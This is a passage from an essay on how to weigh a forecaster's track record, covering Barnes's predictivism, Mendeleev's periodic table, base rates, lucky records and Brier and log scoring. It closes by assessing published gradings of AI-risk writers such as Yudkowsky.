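The probability of the fall in prices was 0.60/0.86, or about 70%, given Peter's beliefs and 0.20/0.86, or about 23%, given Alex's. Someone without either man's special beliefs would have put it at 40%. The fall is therefore evidence for Peter's belief and against Alex's, and Eva's confidence in Alex's belief drops from 50% to 37%. If two people end up equally confident in a theory, but only one of them needed the evidence to get there, that person must have thought the evidence less likely beforehand than the other did.

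If the fall in prices had not changed Eva's mind about R, she would have ended at about 68% with Peter. So when the two men share a likelihood ratio, 18 of Peter's 23 points of advantage come from his endorsing T in advance, and only 5 from the confirmation of his reason. The split would be different with other numbers, but much of the advantage can depend on how much Eva trusted Peter before he had any success.

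A track-record argument depends on the rise in R's probability from 50% to 64%. Suppose Peter also has a theory of car prices, which Eva considers 60% probable if R is true and 20% probable if it isn't. His success with houses raises her probability for the car theory from 40% to about 45%. If the car theory had nothing to do with R, his success would not raise that probability.

### The "miraculous endorsement" argument

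Barnes applies the same reasoning to science as a whole. Philosophers who believe that our best scientific theories are true often argue that the theories' success would otherwise be a miracle. Magnus (2011), in *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism*, explains that Barnes distinguishes two versions of this argument. One of them, the "miraculous theory" argument, explains a particular theory's success by its truth. Barnes, like White, rejects this version because a theory's truth alone doesn't lead anyone to choose it.

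The "miraculous endorsement" argument starts with scientists who keep endorsing theories whose predictions come true. This would be a miracle if they were merely guessing, so they are probably reliable. They could hardly be reliable if their background beliefs were mostly false, so those beliefs are probably at least approximately true. A theory they endorse is then more probable because of the beliefs that led them to it. In Barnes's words, success is "evidence for the credibility of the endorser", and it becomes evidence for the theory only through the endorser.

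At this stage Barnes allows that the background beliefs might be only empirically adequate, meaning that they are right about everything we can observe but may be wrong about what we cannot. Similarly, a public forecaster may predict chip prices correctly for years because she believes they follow a certain curve, even if she is wrong about why they do. Her success confirms her belief in the curve, but it gives much less support to her other theories if they depend on what causes the curve.

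The argument also leads to a regress, because the true background beliefs must have come from somewhere. Barnes thinks the argument's defenders have to explain how science got its first roughly true theories without a miracle. His example is William Bateson, an early champion of Mendelian genetics. According to Barnes, Bateson accepted the theory because he was committed to breeding experiments and to certain ways of analysing numbers, and neither commitment rested on a scientific theory of the day. Magnus replies that breeding experiments could have been misleading, for instance if caged animals inherited their traits differently from wild ones. He sees no harm in admitting that science began with a little luck. Nor does such luck need to worry a reader judging a forecaster, since true beliefs are just as useful if she acquired them by luck. Magnus's other reservation, that expertise has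 limits, is more serious for track-record arguments.

### The critics and Barnes's replies

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Glymour objects mainly to the inference from Peter's endorsement to the existence of R. Barnes argues that competent scientists do not endorse theories on insufficient evidence, so Eva may infer that Peter has a reason. Glymour finds this "rather worse than unconvincing". If being competent only means having coherent probabilities, Peter may have started with a higher probability for T than Alex did, for no reason that would interest anyone else. If Barnes means his claim about competence as a fact about scientists, most of them have been incompetent, since the history of science is full of endorsements that now look premature. If he defines competent scientists as those who endorse only on sufficient evidence, the conclusion is trivial. Glymour finds the calculations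 for the two thought experiments, which make their assumptions explicit, much more convincing.

Leplin objects that people who endorse a theory before anyone has tested its predictions may only discredit themselves. Syrjänen adds that people announce high probabilities for many reasons, including their personality and a wish to seem confident. This worry is reasonable for scientists and greater for public forecasters, who often gain attention by sounding sure. But overconfidence can only explain why somebody made a forecast, not why it came true. If there are enough overconfident forecasters, some will be right by luck, so it matters how many there were, as Barnes also recognises.

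Both objections are reasons for Eva to give R a probability below 50%. If she gives it only 10%, Peter's endorsement raises her probability for T from 20% to 24%, and the fall in prices then raises it to 56%. The advantage over Alex in the experiment with equal likelihood ratios shrinks from 23 points to 6. Her probability for R rises only from 10% to 16%. So the advantage remains despite Glymour's and Leplin's objections as long as Eva thinks Peter might have a good reason, but it may be too small to matter.

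Harker argues instead that Barnes has shown only that, other things being equal, scientists should prefer theories that reputable people endorse, which is a point about reputation more than about prediction. Syrjänen agrees and considers the problem fatal, because if Eva trusts Alex and he gives T a higher probability than she does, she should infer that he has further reasons for believing T, whether or not he made any predictions.

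The last row of the table partly supports this. Alex's 86% moves Eva from the 50% she would have reached alone to 63%, although he predicted nothing. If she were certain that both men's background beliefs were true, she would end at 86% whichever of them she met. Because she doesn't fully trust those beliefs, which man she meets still makes a difference of about ten points. Syrjänen anticipates something like this, and replies that if success merely removes doubts about the predictor, Barnes is falling back on the familiar suspicion of accommodators. That doesn't seem true of this example, because Eva does not suspect Alex of fudging or giving in to pressure. She is unsure whether his beliefs are true, and the fall in prices is evidence that they are not.

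Barnes answered Harker, Leplin and Glymour in 2014, in *The roots of predictivism*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he concentrated on his account of novelty, the claim that predictivism has two roots, and why Mendeleev's predictions carried special weight. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz (2014), in *Introduction*, report that he clarified why his view concerns virtuous endorsers and defended it against the charge that it isn't really predictivism. Syrjänen says that Barnes answered Harker by restating the main features of his account. The restatement does contain an answer to Harker, because an accommodator's reputation cannot supply the confirmation that success gives to R. Whether it answers Glymour is less clear, because a virtuous endorser's high probability comes from background beliefs that may be nothing more than a hunch.

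In 2016 the philosopher Mario Alai made the opposite objection, that Barnes's account gives the theory too little credit. He argues that we need to explain how someone managed to construct a successful theory, as well as why people endorsed it, and that true background beliefs can't explain this without a sound scientific method. He also thinks that some astonishing predictions make a theory practically certain, whereas Barnes can explain only a modest increase in its probability. On Alai's own view, as Syrjänen sets it out, a theory predicts surprising facts of a new kind because it contains enough truth to entail them. He thinks the theorist found such a theory by using a method that reliably aims at the truth, and that the method is reliable because it correctly assumes that nature is simple and uniform.

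Alai has a point about theories that entail the predicted facts. Someone with excellent background beliefs can still endorse a false theory, so her beliefs alone would not explain why a theory she endorsed made a series of precise and surprising predictions that all came true. But this doesn't support a theory of human extinction whose author made correct forecasts about chips, because the theory did not entail those forecasts and so its truth cannot explain them.

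### Mendeleev as a test case

Barnes tests his account on Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1869 the table had question marks for unknown elements with atomic weights of 45, 68 and 70. Chemists later found scandium at 44.6, gallium at 69.2 and germanium at 72. Barnes argues that these predictions, unlike the known elements in the table, could give other chemists confirmation of Mendeleev's background beliefs about chemistry and method.

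Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, describe a belief that fits this account well, although they reject the usual story about the predictions. The German chemist Lothar Meyer called his own table essentially identical to Mendeleev's, but he treated the pattern as a working hypothesis and thought it rash to change accepted atomic weights on such an uncertain basis. Mendeleev considered the pattern a strict law of nature, and he was willing to change accepted weights that did not fit it and to predict undiscovered elements. If chemists reasoned as Barnes says, the discovery of gallium should have raised their opinion of Mendeleev's judgment more than their opinion of Meyer's.

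The historian Stephen Brush searched late nineteenth-century chemistry journals and textbooks for signs of such a change. He found that journals mentioned the periodic law much more often after the discovery of gallium, and that most of the increase was clearly connected with Mendeleev's prediction. He concluded that many chemists gave a predicted element more credit than a known one that fitted the table, but "not thirty-one times as much", the ratio needed for two new elements to count for as much as the 62 old ones. Brush reached this conclusion reluctantly, having found no sign in earlier studies of other theories, including general relativity, that scientists gave predictions extra weight.

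Scerri and Worrall reply by pointing to the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society gave jointly to Mendeleev and to Meyer, who had predicted no elements. In the citation, the Society praised the "marvellous regularity" with which properties recur among the known elements and did not mention any new ones. Scerri and Worrall also point out that many of the textbooks in Brush's survey discuss the periodic law without mentioning the predictions. In their view, Mendeleev's table gained acceptance gradually, and fitting argon into the table, which nobody had predicted, counted at least as much as predicting gallium.

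Mendeleev was often wrong. One historian's list of his later predictions contains five successes and four failures. In 1904 he was certain that there were elements lighter than hydrogen, and he calculated an atomic weight of 0.17 for one he called newtonium, which he thought made up the ether that carried light. Most of these failures came too late to influence the Royal Society, but they affect what his early successes show about his beliefs. His confidence in the pattern led him to much better predictions about gaps inside the table than about elements lighter than hydrogen.

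Barnes dismisses the argument from the medal as a "classic fallacy of social science", assuming that people do what they say they are doing. The predictions might have been the most important evidence for the periodic law even if neither the citation nor the textbooks mentioned them. Glymour calls this answer glib. Barnes could have checked whether the citations for other Davy Medals that the Society awarded for successful predictions mention those predictions. If they do, the omission from Mendeleev's citation is some evidence that his predictions mattered less to the award. Brush's evidence calls for the same caution, since journals may have mentioned the periodic law more often simply because the discovery of a predicted element was exciting news.

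Scerri, in *Response to Barnes's critique of Scerri and Worrall*, complains that Barnes took him and Worrall to be defending predictivism, when they wanted to show that the known elements mattered about as much as the new ones. Votsis and colleagues report that for Schindler, Mendeleev's predictions counted only because they showed that atomic weight orders the elements. Pulkkinen, in *The Value of Completeness*, argues against using the case as an example for either side, because Mendeleev's wish for a complete system guided his predictions.

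Even if Brush is right that the predictions impressed chemists, that does not show they did so in the way Barnes describes. In 1877 the chemist William Crookes wrote that he awaited the discovery of the element now called germanium mainly for what it would show about the theory. This is good evidence that he cared about the prediction, but he was apparently thinking of the periodic law, not Mendeleev's credibility. Evidence for Barnes would have to show that the discoveries led chemists to trust Mendeleev more on other questions, or to accept the particular beliefs that had made him so confident.

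### Surveys and experiments

Glymour regrets that Barnes rests a claim about how people reason on a single disputed episode, and asks why philosophers who make such claims don't run psychological experiments. Schindler's survey, in which a small majority of natural scientists preferred predicted evidence, is a step towards this. But Schindler asked scientists for their general opinion instead of running an experiment in which they judged particular theories, and accepts that what they say may not match what they do. The question also left out who made the prediction, so we can't tell from the answers whether respondents credited the theory or the theorist.

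An experiment could test Barnes's claim by giving two groups the same theory and the same data. It would tell one group that the theorist endorsed the theory before the data came in, and the other that she endorsed it afterwards, then ask both how probable the theory is. It would also need to ask about a second theory of hers that the data do not bear on directly. If people respond as Barnes expects, the group told of a prediction should also give the second theory a higher probability, at least when it seems to depend on the same background beliefs.

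## Counting misses, lucky guesses and easy questions

Eva knew what Peter had predicted and saw how it turned out, but people who read about a public forecaster usually hear of the successes first and may never learn how many other forecasts there were. Barnes (2009), in *The predicting community*, a chapter of his book on predictivism, introduces the problem with Jeane Dixon, one of the best-known astrologers of the twentieth century. Her most famous prediction was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, but she also made a great many predictions that failed, which people largely ignored. The mathematician John Allen Paulos called this tendency to advertise successful predictions and ignore unsuccessful ones the "Jeane Dixon effect".

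Suppose someone answers sixty yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. She gets about thirty right, so an admirer can easily find ten correct forecasts to print in an article. He could find ten just as easily if she were an excellent forecaster, so the ten he prints have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If she had made only those ten forecasts, the likelihood ratio would be 1,024 in favor of a perfect forecaster over a guesser. A reader who wants to use her record therefore has to collect every forecast she published on the subject between two dates, and to choose the subject and the dates before checking the results.

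### Lucky records in a crowd

Counting one person's misses is not enough if many other people were forecasting too. Gardner, in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, discusses an octopus that picked the right result of eight World Cup matches in a row. A coin has a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. Millions of people also made predictions about the tournament, so he thinks some perfect records were to be expected by luck. He compares them with Bill Miller, a fund manager who beat the S&P 500 share index fifteen years in a row. A manager with an even chance of beating the index each year has a 1 in 32,768 chance of doing so in fifteen given years. Among 10,000 such managers, there is about a 26% chance that at least one does it, and a higher chance if the fifteen years can begin at any time.

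Now let 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so

$$P(\text{at least one flawless record}) = 1 - \left(\frac{1023}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.62$$

A flawless record is more likely to be luck when fewer of the forecasters are good. In the table below, some forecasters are perfect and the rest guess.

| Number of forecasters | Share who are perfect | Flawless records from perfect forecasters | Flawless records expected from luck | Share of flawless records that belong to perfect forecasters |
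|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 967 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 976 | 9% |

As the number of forecasters grows, flawless records due to luck and those due to skill increase in the same proportion. So if we know what share of forecasters are good, the size of the crowd is no reason to discount a flawless record.

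We usually don't know the base rate, so it helps to count the successes. Barnes assumes that people endorse theories with successful predictions too often for chance to explain, which he calls the high frequency assumption. If they did so less often, any particular success might come from false background beliefs that happened to lead someone to a theory with true consequences. In a crowd of 1,000 guessers we should expect about one flawless record, but if one person in 100 is a perfect predictor and the rest guess, we should expect about eleven. If we find eleven, we can be fairly sure that most of those people weren't guessing, while luck explains a single flawless record well enough.

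According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes also studies how a success counts for less when people make many predictions. In the table, this happens if the additional predictions come mostly from guessers, because guessers lower the base rate.

### Chosen beforehand or noticed afterwards

The size of the crowd also matters when we are unsure whether anybody can forecast the subject at all. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that either all 1,000 forecasters are guessing or each has a 1 in 100 chance of being perfect. She picks one at random before the results are known, and that forecaster gets all ten questions right. The probability of this was about 0.1% if everybody is guessing and 1.1% otherwise. The likelihood ratio is about 11, which raises the probability that some people can forecast these questions from 50% to 92%. The probability that this forecaster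 is perfect is now 84%.

Suppose instead that a newspaper waits for the results, searches all 1,000 records, and prints an article about somebody who got all ten right, without mentioning how many others did. It had a 62% chance of finding such a person even if everybody was guessing, and was almost certain to find one if some people could forecast these questions, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.6. The probability that some people can forecast them rises to 62%, and the probability that the person in the article is a perfect forecaster is about 56%.

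Readers usually hear of a public forecaster because some of her forecasts came true. They can partly correct for this selection by finding out how many comparable people were forecasting and how many of them did equally well. They can also start a new count of her hits and misses on the day they first hear of her, since her later forecasts did not bring her to their attention.

### The base-rate objection

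People are bad at taking base rates into account. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, illustrate this with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them is ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. The tempting answer is 95%, and even physicians often get such problems wrong.

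Magnus and Callender think philosophers make the same mistake when they use the miracle argument for scientific theories. Success may be a good test for truth, but if true theories are rare enough, most successful theories will still be false. Nobody can count all the theories scientists have ever considered. Counting only those scientists now accept would give a biased sample, because scientists chose them partly for their success. And if we had independent grounds for thinking most of them are true, we wouldn't need the argument.

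This objection is less damaging to an inference about a forecaster. A patient who has the disease will eventually develop symptoms, whereas true theories, as Magnus and Callender put it, "merely continue to be true". Good forecasters are more like the patient, because they tend to stay accurate on new questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports this pattern. Anyone who puts the same questions to a large group can also estimate how many good forecasters it contains. Magnus and Callender accept that base rates are often available in particular cases. When physicists looked for the W particle, for example, they could use independently tested theories to work out how often other events would imitate it.

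Magnus later wrote that the objection applies most readily to the "miraculous theory" argument, which Barnes also rejects. But Barnes still needs to know how often endorsements fail for his own argument about endorsers. His high frequency assumption takes the place of a base rate, and checking it would require counting failed endorsements as well as successful ones.

Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the objection assumes a random draw from a population, which we cannot assume for scientific theories. Forecasters aren't random draws either. A reader who knows that a forecaster has designed chips for twenty years shouldn't start from the base rate of reliability among everyone who has an opinion about chips, but she still has to start from some probability that he is reliable. The philosopher Stathis Psillos defended the miracle argument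 by pointing to cases where one can properly ignore base rates, but Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, argues that this defence fails.

### Correct predictions of extreme events

Forecasters mostly become famous by correctly predicting unusual events. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that such a success may be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments, and forecasts of interest rates and inflation that the Wall Street Journal collected from economists every quarter.

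The forecasts ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, according to a critical post on the blog Daily Speculations. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. They measured how often each economist made such forecasts when the outcome was also that far from the average. This rate had a 0.53 correlation with the economist's average error, so those who called more of the extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

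*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), an interview with Harvard Business Review, describes the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts. He had six, but his forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the final period by predicting high inflation, which he credited to a visit to a jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

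According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a few signals predict them often. Suppose a careful economist forecasts an extreme outcome in 2% of quarters and is right half the time, and a reckless one does so in 30% of quarters and is right one time in twenty. The careful economist then correctly forecasts an extreme outcome in 1% of quarters and the reckless one in 1.5%. Someone who learns only that an economist has just called an extreme outcome correctly should think it slightly less likely than before that he is careful. Looking up his misses as well would help her tell which kind of economist he is, because the careful one has one miss for every hit and the reckless one has nineteen.

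One fair objection in the post on Daily Speculations is that three years is too short a period. Another objection there is that anyone who makes many forecasts far from the average will naturally have large errors. This is much the same mechanism that Denrell and Fang describe, so it makes their correlation less surprising but doesn't refute it. The sample also raises some doubt. Denrell says he and Fang chose these economists because, unlike television pundits, they had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce, who also studied the Wall Street Journal's panel, found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions, perhaps because they had more to gain from attention.

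Denrell goes too far when he says that successful bold predictions are no sign of competence. If the careful economist forecast an extreme outcome in 4% of quarters and was right four times out of five, he would have a hit in 3.2% of quarters, about twice as often as the reckless one, so a hit would be evidence of competence. Whether it is depends largely on how predictable the extreme events are, and Denrell himself says that luck matters less where success requires well-defined skills.

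*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) later reported a similar reversal in a simulation of 10,000 numbers, each with a predictable part and a random part. A perfect forecaster predicted the predictable part, and an "extremist" predicted the same number plus 2.5. Across all the numbers, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But among the largest 5%, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35 for the perfect forecaster.

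People who judge forecasters only after a disaster make the same selection. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, although the Supreme Court acquitted them three years later. Lerch and colleagues point out that if only disasters count, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy. They advise grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, a reader would look at every time someone predicted a crash, not only at the crashes.

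### Scoring forecasts for difficulty

A correct forecast deserves little credit if everybody expected the event. A reader can therefore compare the forecaster's probability with her rivals', or with the result of extending a simple trend. Many experts do badly in such comparisons. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Mitchell and Pearce found that most of the Wall Street Journal's forecasters could not beat a random walk, which roughly means predicting that a rate will stay where it is.

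There are two common ways to score probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that a forecaster gives an event, and let $o$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = (q - o)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log score} = \ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

Brier scores and log scores are better the closer they are to 0, which is a perfect score. The table shows the scores for three forecasts by a chip analyst and by her rivals.

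| Forecast | Did it happen? | Analyst | Rivals | Brier, analyst | Brier, rivals | Log, analyst | Log, rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales rise next year | Yes | 95% | 90% | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| A new kind of chip outsells the old one within three years | Yes | 60% | 10% | 0.1600 | 0.8100 | −0.51 | −2.30 |
| A large chipmaker goes bankrupt within three years | No | 70% | 5% | 0.4900 | 0.0025 | −1.20 | −0.05 |
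| Average (Brier) or total (log) | | | | 0.22 | 0.27 | −1.77 | −2.46 |

If we count any probability above 50% as a "yes", the analyst and her rivals each got two out of three right. The log scores favor the analyst, because she took the new chip seriously when nobody else did. The totals differ by 0.69, so if the questions are independent, the likelihood ratio is $e^{0.69}$, or 2, which means these three results were twice as probable by her figures as by theirs. The forecast about chip sales contributed almost nothing to the ratio. An admirer who left out the bankruptcy would get a ratio of 6.3.

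Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster. Someone who said 50% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and beaten the rivals. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that tournament organizers start with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions, then pick the top 2%. Few public forecasters have published 100 forecasts that anyone could score.

Both scores are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 70% chance, her expected Brier score is 0.21 if she says 70% and a worse 0.30 if she says 100%. The scores differ mainly in how they penalize extreme confidence. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinitely bad log score if it happens. The log score therefore penalizes people more heavily for ruling out rare disasters.

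It is risky to compare scores on different questions. If an event's real chance is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, then

$$\text{expected Brier score} = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term depends only on the question. Someone who knows the exact chances will average 0.25 on coin tosses but about 0.05 on events with a 95% chance, so a forecaster can improve her average by answering easy questions. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues describe a ranking of 68 market forecasters, based on 6,582 forecasts, in which every forecast had the same weight and there was no adjustment for how many each person had made. Published Brier scores can also use different scales. In AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, someone who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32. That is twice the 0.16 given by the formula above, because the tournament's scores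 added up the errors for both possible outcomes.

### Vague forecasts

Most public forecasts don't come with a probability, and many don't even make clear what would count as a miss. "Banks are heading for trouble" has no date, so it can never fail. Suppose a sympathetic reader would accept such a forecast as correct in 80% of possible outcomes. Then a guesser has an 80% chance of success, and even a perfect forecaster can get a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. Ten independent successes of this kind give a ratio of about 9, compared with 1,024 for ten correct answers to yes-or-no questions with even odds.

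The best way to score an ambiguous forecast is to ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to write down what would make it true or false, and by when. If everyone already knows the outcome, a reader can score the forecast on both a generous and a strict reading, and see whether the choice changes her opinion of the forecaster. She should do this for apparent misses too, since a hostile reader can choose an interpretation as easily as an admirer can. A forecast shouldn't count as a hit or a miss if no outcome could have refuted it, or if it depended on a condition that was never met, such as a rise in interest rates.

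Words such as "likely" are also best read as a range of probabilities. If rivals gave an event a 50% chance and the forecaster called it likely, she might have meant anything from 60% to 90%. Her likelihood ratio against them is then between 1.2 and 1.8 if the event happened, and between 0.8 and 0.2 if it didn't. When the range is this wide, reporting it is better than picking a number in the middle.

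### Forecasters who grade themselves

Forecasters often decide for themselves whether they were right. Tetlock's experts showed hindsight bias and were self-serving when they considered how things might have gone otherwise. Those who strongly disliked uncertainty were especially likely to exaggerate how much better than chance they had done on long-range forecasts in their own field.

Dellsén's worry that predicted data are more open to manipulation than accommodated data therefore applies to them. A scientist who accommodates her data can change the theory to fit them, so she has no need to tamper with them. Dellsén includes unintentional fraud, in which researchers also deceive themselves. He notes that people who manipulate data change values less often than they leave out measurements that don't fit, and the Jeane Dixon effect also works by omission.

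Dellsén cites an analysis of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had. These figures cover scientists in general, so they don't show that fraud is more common among those who make predictions. The argument for that claim relies on motive and on cases such as Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. Mendel's laws predicted three yellow peas for every green one, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher concluded from a series of such results that somebody had falsified most of the data to match Mendel's expectations, though he suspected an assistant rather than Mendel himself.

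To allow for uncertain data, Dellsén uses a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If $D$ is the reported result and $H$ the hypothesis, the new probability of $H$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid D)\,P_{\text{new}}(D) + P(H \mid \text{not-}D)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not-}D)$$

The rule also applies when $H$ is the hypothesis that a forecaster is reliable. The financial advisor's chance of being reliable rose from 10% to 25% when his forecast came true. If it had failed, his chance would have fallen to about 1.6%. Of a hundred such advisors, 36 make a correct forecast and 64 don't. If all 36 report a success, and so do half of the other 64, then only 36 of the 68 reports, or 53%, are true. An advisor who reports a success therefore has a 0.53 × 25% + 0.47 × 1.6%, or 14%, chance of being reliable, so his report is much weaker evidence than a success that somebody else has checked.

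Dellsén accepts that the risk is small if other people can easily check the data, because fraud would then be foolish. A forecaster can hardly misreport who won an election, but she has much more freedom to decide whether "trouble" for the banks arrived. Dellsén still thinks prediction may have the advantages that Maher and others claim for it, and sees no general way to tell which consideration is stronger. Most of the conflict disappears for a public forecaster if somebody else grades her predictions.

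The grader should preferably not be a supporter of the forecaster. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made electric sparks look slightly brighter. N-rays do not exist, but more than forty French scientists reported seeing the effect. They were probably sincere, and they knew what they were supposed to see. A grader who gets the forecasts without the forecaster's name has less reason to see a hit where there isn't one.

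## The records of writers who warn of AI risk

Published gradings of writers who warn of AI risk mostly fall short of that standard. The graders knew whose forecasts they were reading, and some were grading their own. Few of the forecasts included a probability. The forecasts are still worth examining individually because they test different beliefs, and a writer can be right about how fast AI improves without knowing whether it will turn against humans.

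### Garfinkel's case against special deference to Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop the argument that AI could cause human extinction. By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that it almost certainly would. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, agreed that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject more than anyone. But he argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on AI risk. He thought Yudkowsky's record was at best fairly mixed, and that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

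He gave six examples, five of which concern what Yudkowsky believed about technology:

| Date | Yudkowsky's view | Probability he gave | Position in late 2026 | Background belief at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology would arrive suddenly, by 2010, and lead to extinction by default | None | Wrong | A few breakthroughs can quickly transform the world |
| 2001 | His small team would build AI beyond human ability between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | None | Wrong | A small group with the right theory can build general AI |
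| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would find a key insight, and its AI would then race ahead of everyone | None, but it was his typical scenario | Has not happened, and progress has taken vast computing power | Insight matters more than computing power |
| Early 2010s | AI would cause extinction | About 50% | Open | AI will gain power suddenly, and its goals will be dangerous by default |
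| 2016 | Theorems about rational choice ("coherence arguments") help to show that advanced AI is dangerous | None | Researchers disagree | Results about ideal agents apply to real AI systems |

Only the forecasts of 1999 and 2001 have clearly failed, and Garfinkel calls the other three more disputable. He objects that Yudkowsky was more confident about the 50% and the coherence arguments than his reasons allowed. To check this, a reader has to assess those reasons herself, which she hoped a track record would let her avoid. Garfinkel's sixth example is that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

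Garfinkel describes the examples as cherry-picked and says a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. But he thought the selection was fair because many readers already respected Yudkowsky greatly and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. Garfinkel later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists years earlier and came away with the impression that some dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. When he wrote the post, he used the first examples that came to mind.

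These misses are probably better evidence than most. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a large part of the reason for founding the institute where Yudkowsky works, and the hope of building general AI with a small team then occupied Yudkowsky for years. A critic can find some misses in anyone's twenty-five years of publications, but few people have many beliefs this important, so the critic has fewer to choose from. Garfinkel considered claiming that these were the main beliefs behind Yudkowsky's work, but decided he could not defend this.

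### Replies to Garfinkel

Yudkowsky asks visitors to his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. He was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and one defender compared citing it to digging up somebody's high-school essays. The 2001 forecast came with a warning that it was only a guess and depended on funding.

A forecast stays on the forecaster's record after he disowns it, but it is weaker evidence about his later forecasts if he has also changed how he makes them. Garfinkel found little sign that Yudkowsky had done so. When Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mainly regretted failing to see how hard it would be to make AI safe, and said little about having been too confident. Garfinkel also didn't accept the comparison with school essays, since few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone and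 start an organisation to prevent it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a list of misses like Garfinkel's favors people who have never made big claims. He thought most of Yudkowsky's rivals had avoided such a list only because they hadn't had the early insights either. He wrote that on a new and difficult subject, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He added that effective altruists, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good, had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. He considered this much better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

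Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probabilities unusually good. Suppose that in 2020 someone put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, though these stayed much closer to zero than to 50%. This shift towards the warning doesn't show that 50% had been a sensible figure.

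Yudkowsky's writing also persuaded many of the people who now agree with him, so their agreement is not an independent test of whether he was right. His early judgment that AI would matter a great deal is a better candidate for a successful prediction, since few people shared it and it has clearly come true. But it supports the belief that AI would become powerful, which optimists now hold too.

Ngo and Garfinkel also wanted to use track records for different purposes. Ngo thought a track record should mainly help us decide which ideas to take seriously, so he would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. He thought that an error of a factor of two in a probability would rarely change a funding decision. Another commenter replied that the errors could be far larger. If the chance of extinction from AI is 99.99%, the commenter's guess at Yudkowsky's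 figure, then preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone makes a difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. Yudkowsky's originality can therefore count heavily in deciding what to read, but anyone using his views to divide a budget also needs his probabilities to be good.

### Bold calls by people who disagree about risk

Yudkowsky appeals to track records himself. In a long 2021 argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to transform the world more gradually, he claimed to have done better than the economist Robin Hanson in an earlier debate. He also credited two other people with bold, correct predictions about AI. Demis Hassabis had predicted that deep learning would work at all, and then that he could use it to master Go. Dario Amodei had predicted that simply making neural networks larger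 would produce systems like GPT-2 and GPT-3, when that approach could have failed.

Hassabis and Amodei run Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies competing to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky expects to kill everyone, and they evidently consider the risk worth taking. If bold, correct predictions about AI were a good reason to accept someone's theory of the risk, we would have to accept theories that contradict each other. Such predictions don't settle how dangerous AI is. Amodei, for example, was right that larger networks would keep improving, which makes powerful AI more likely to arrive soon, but people with very different views about its dangers believed the same thing.

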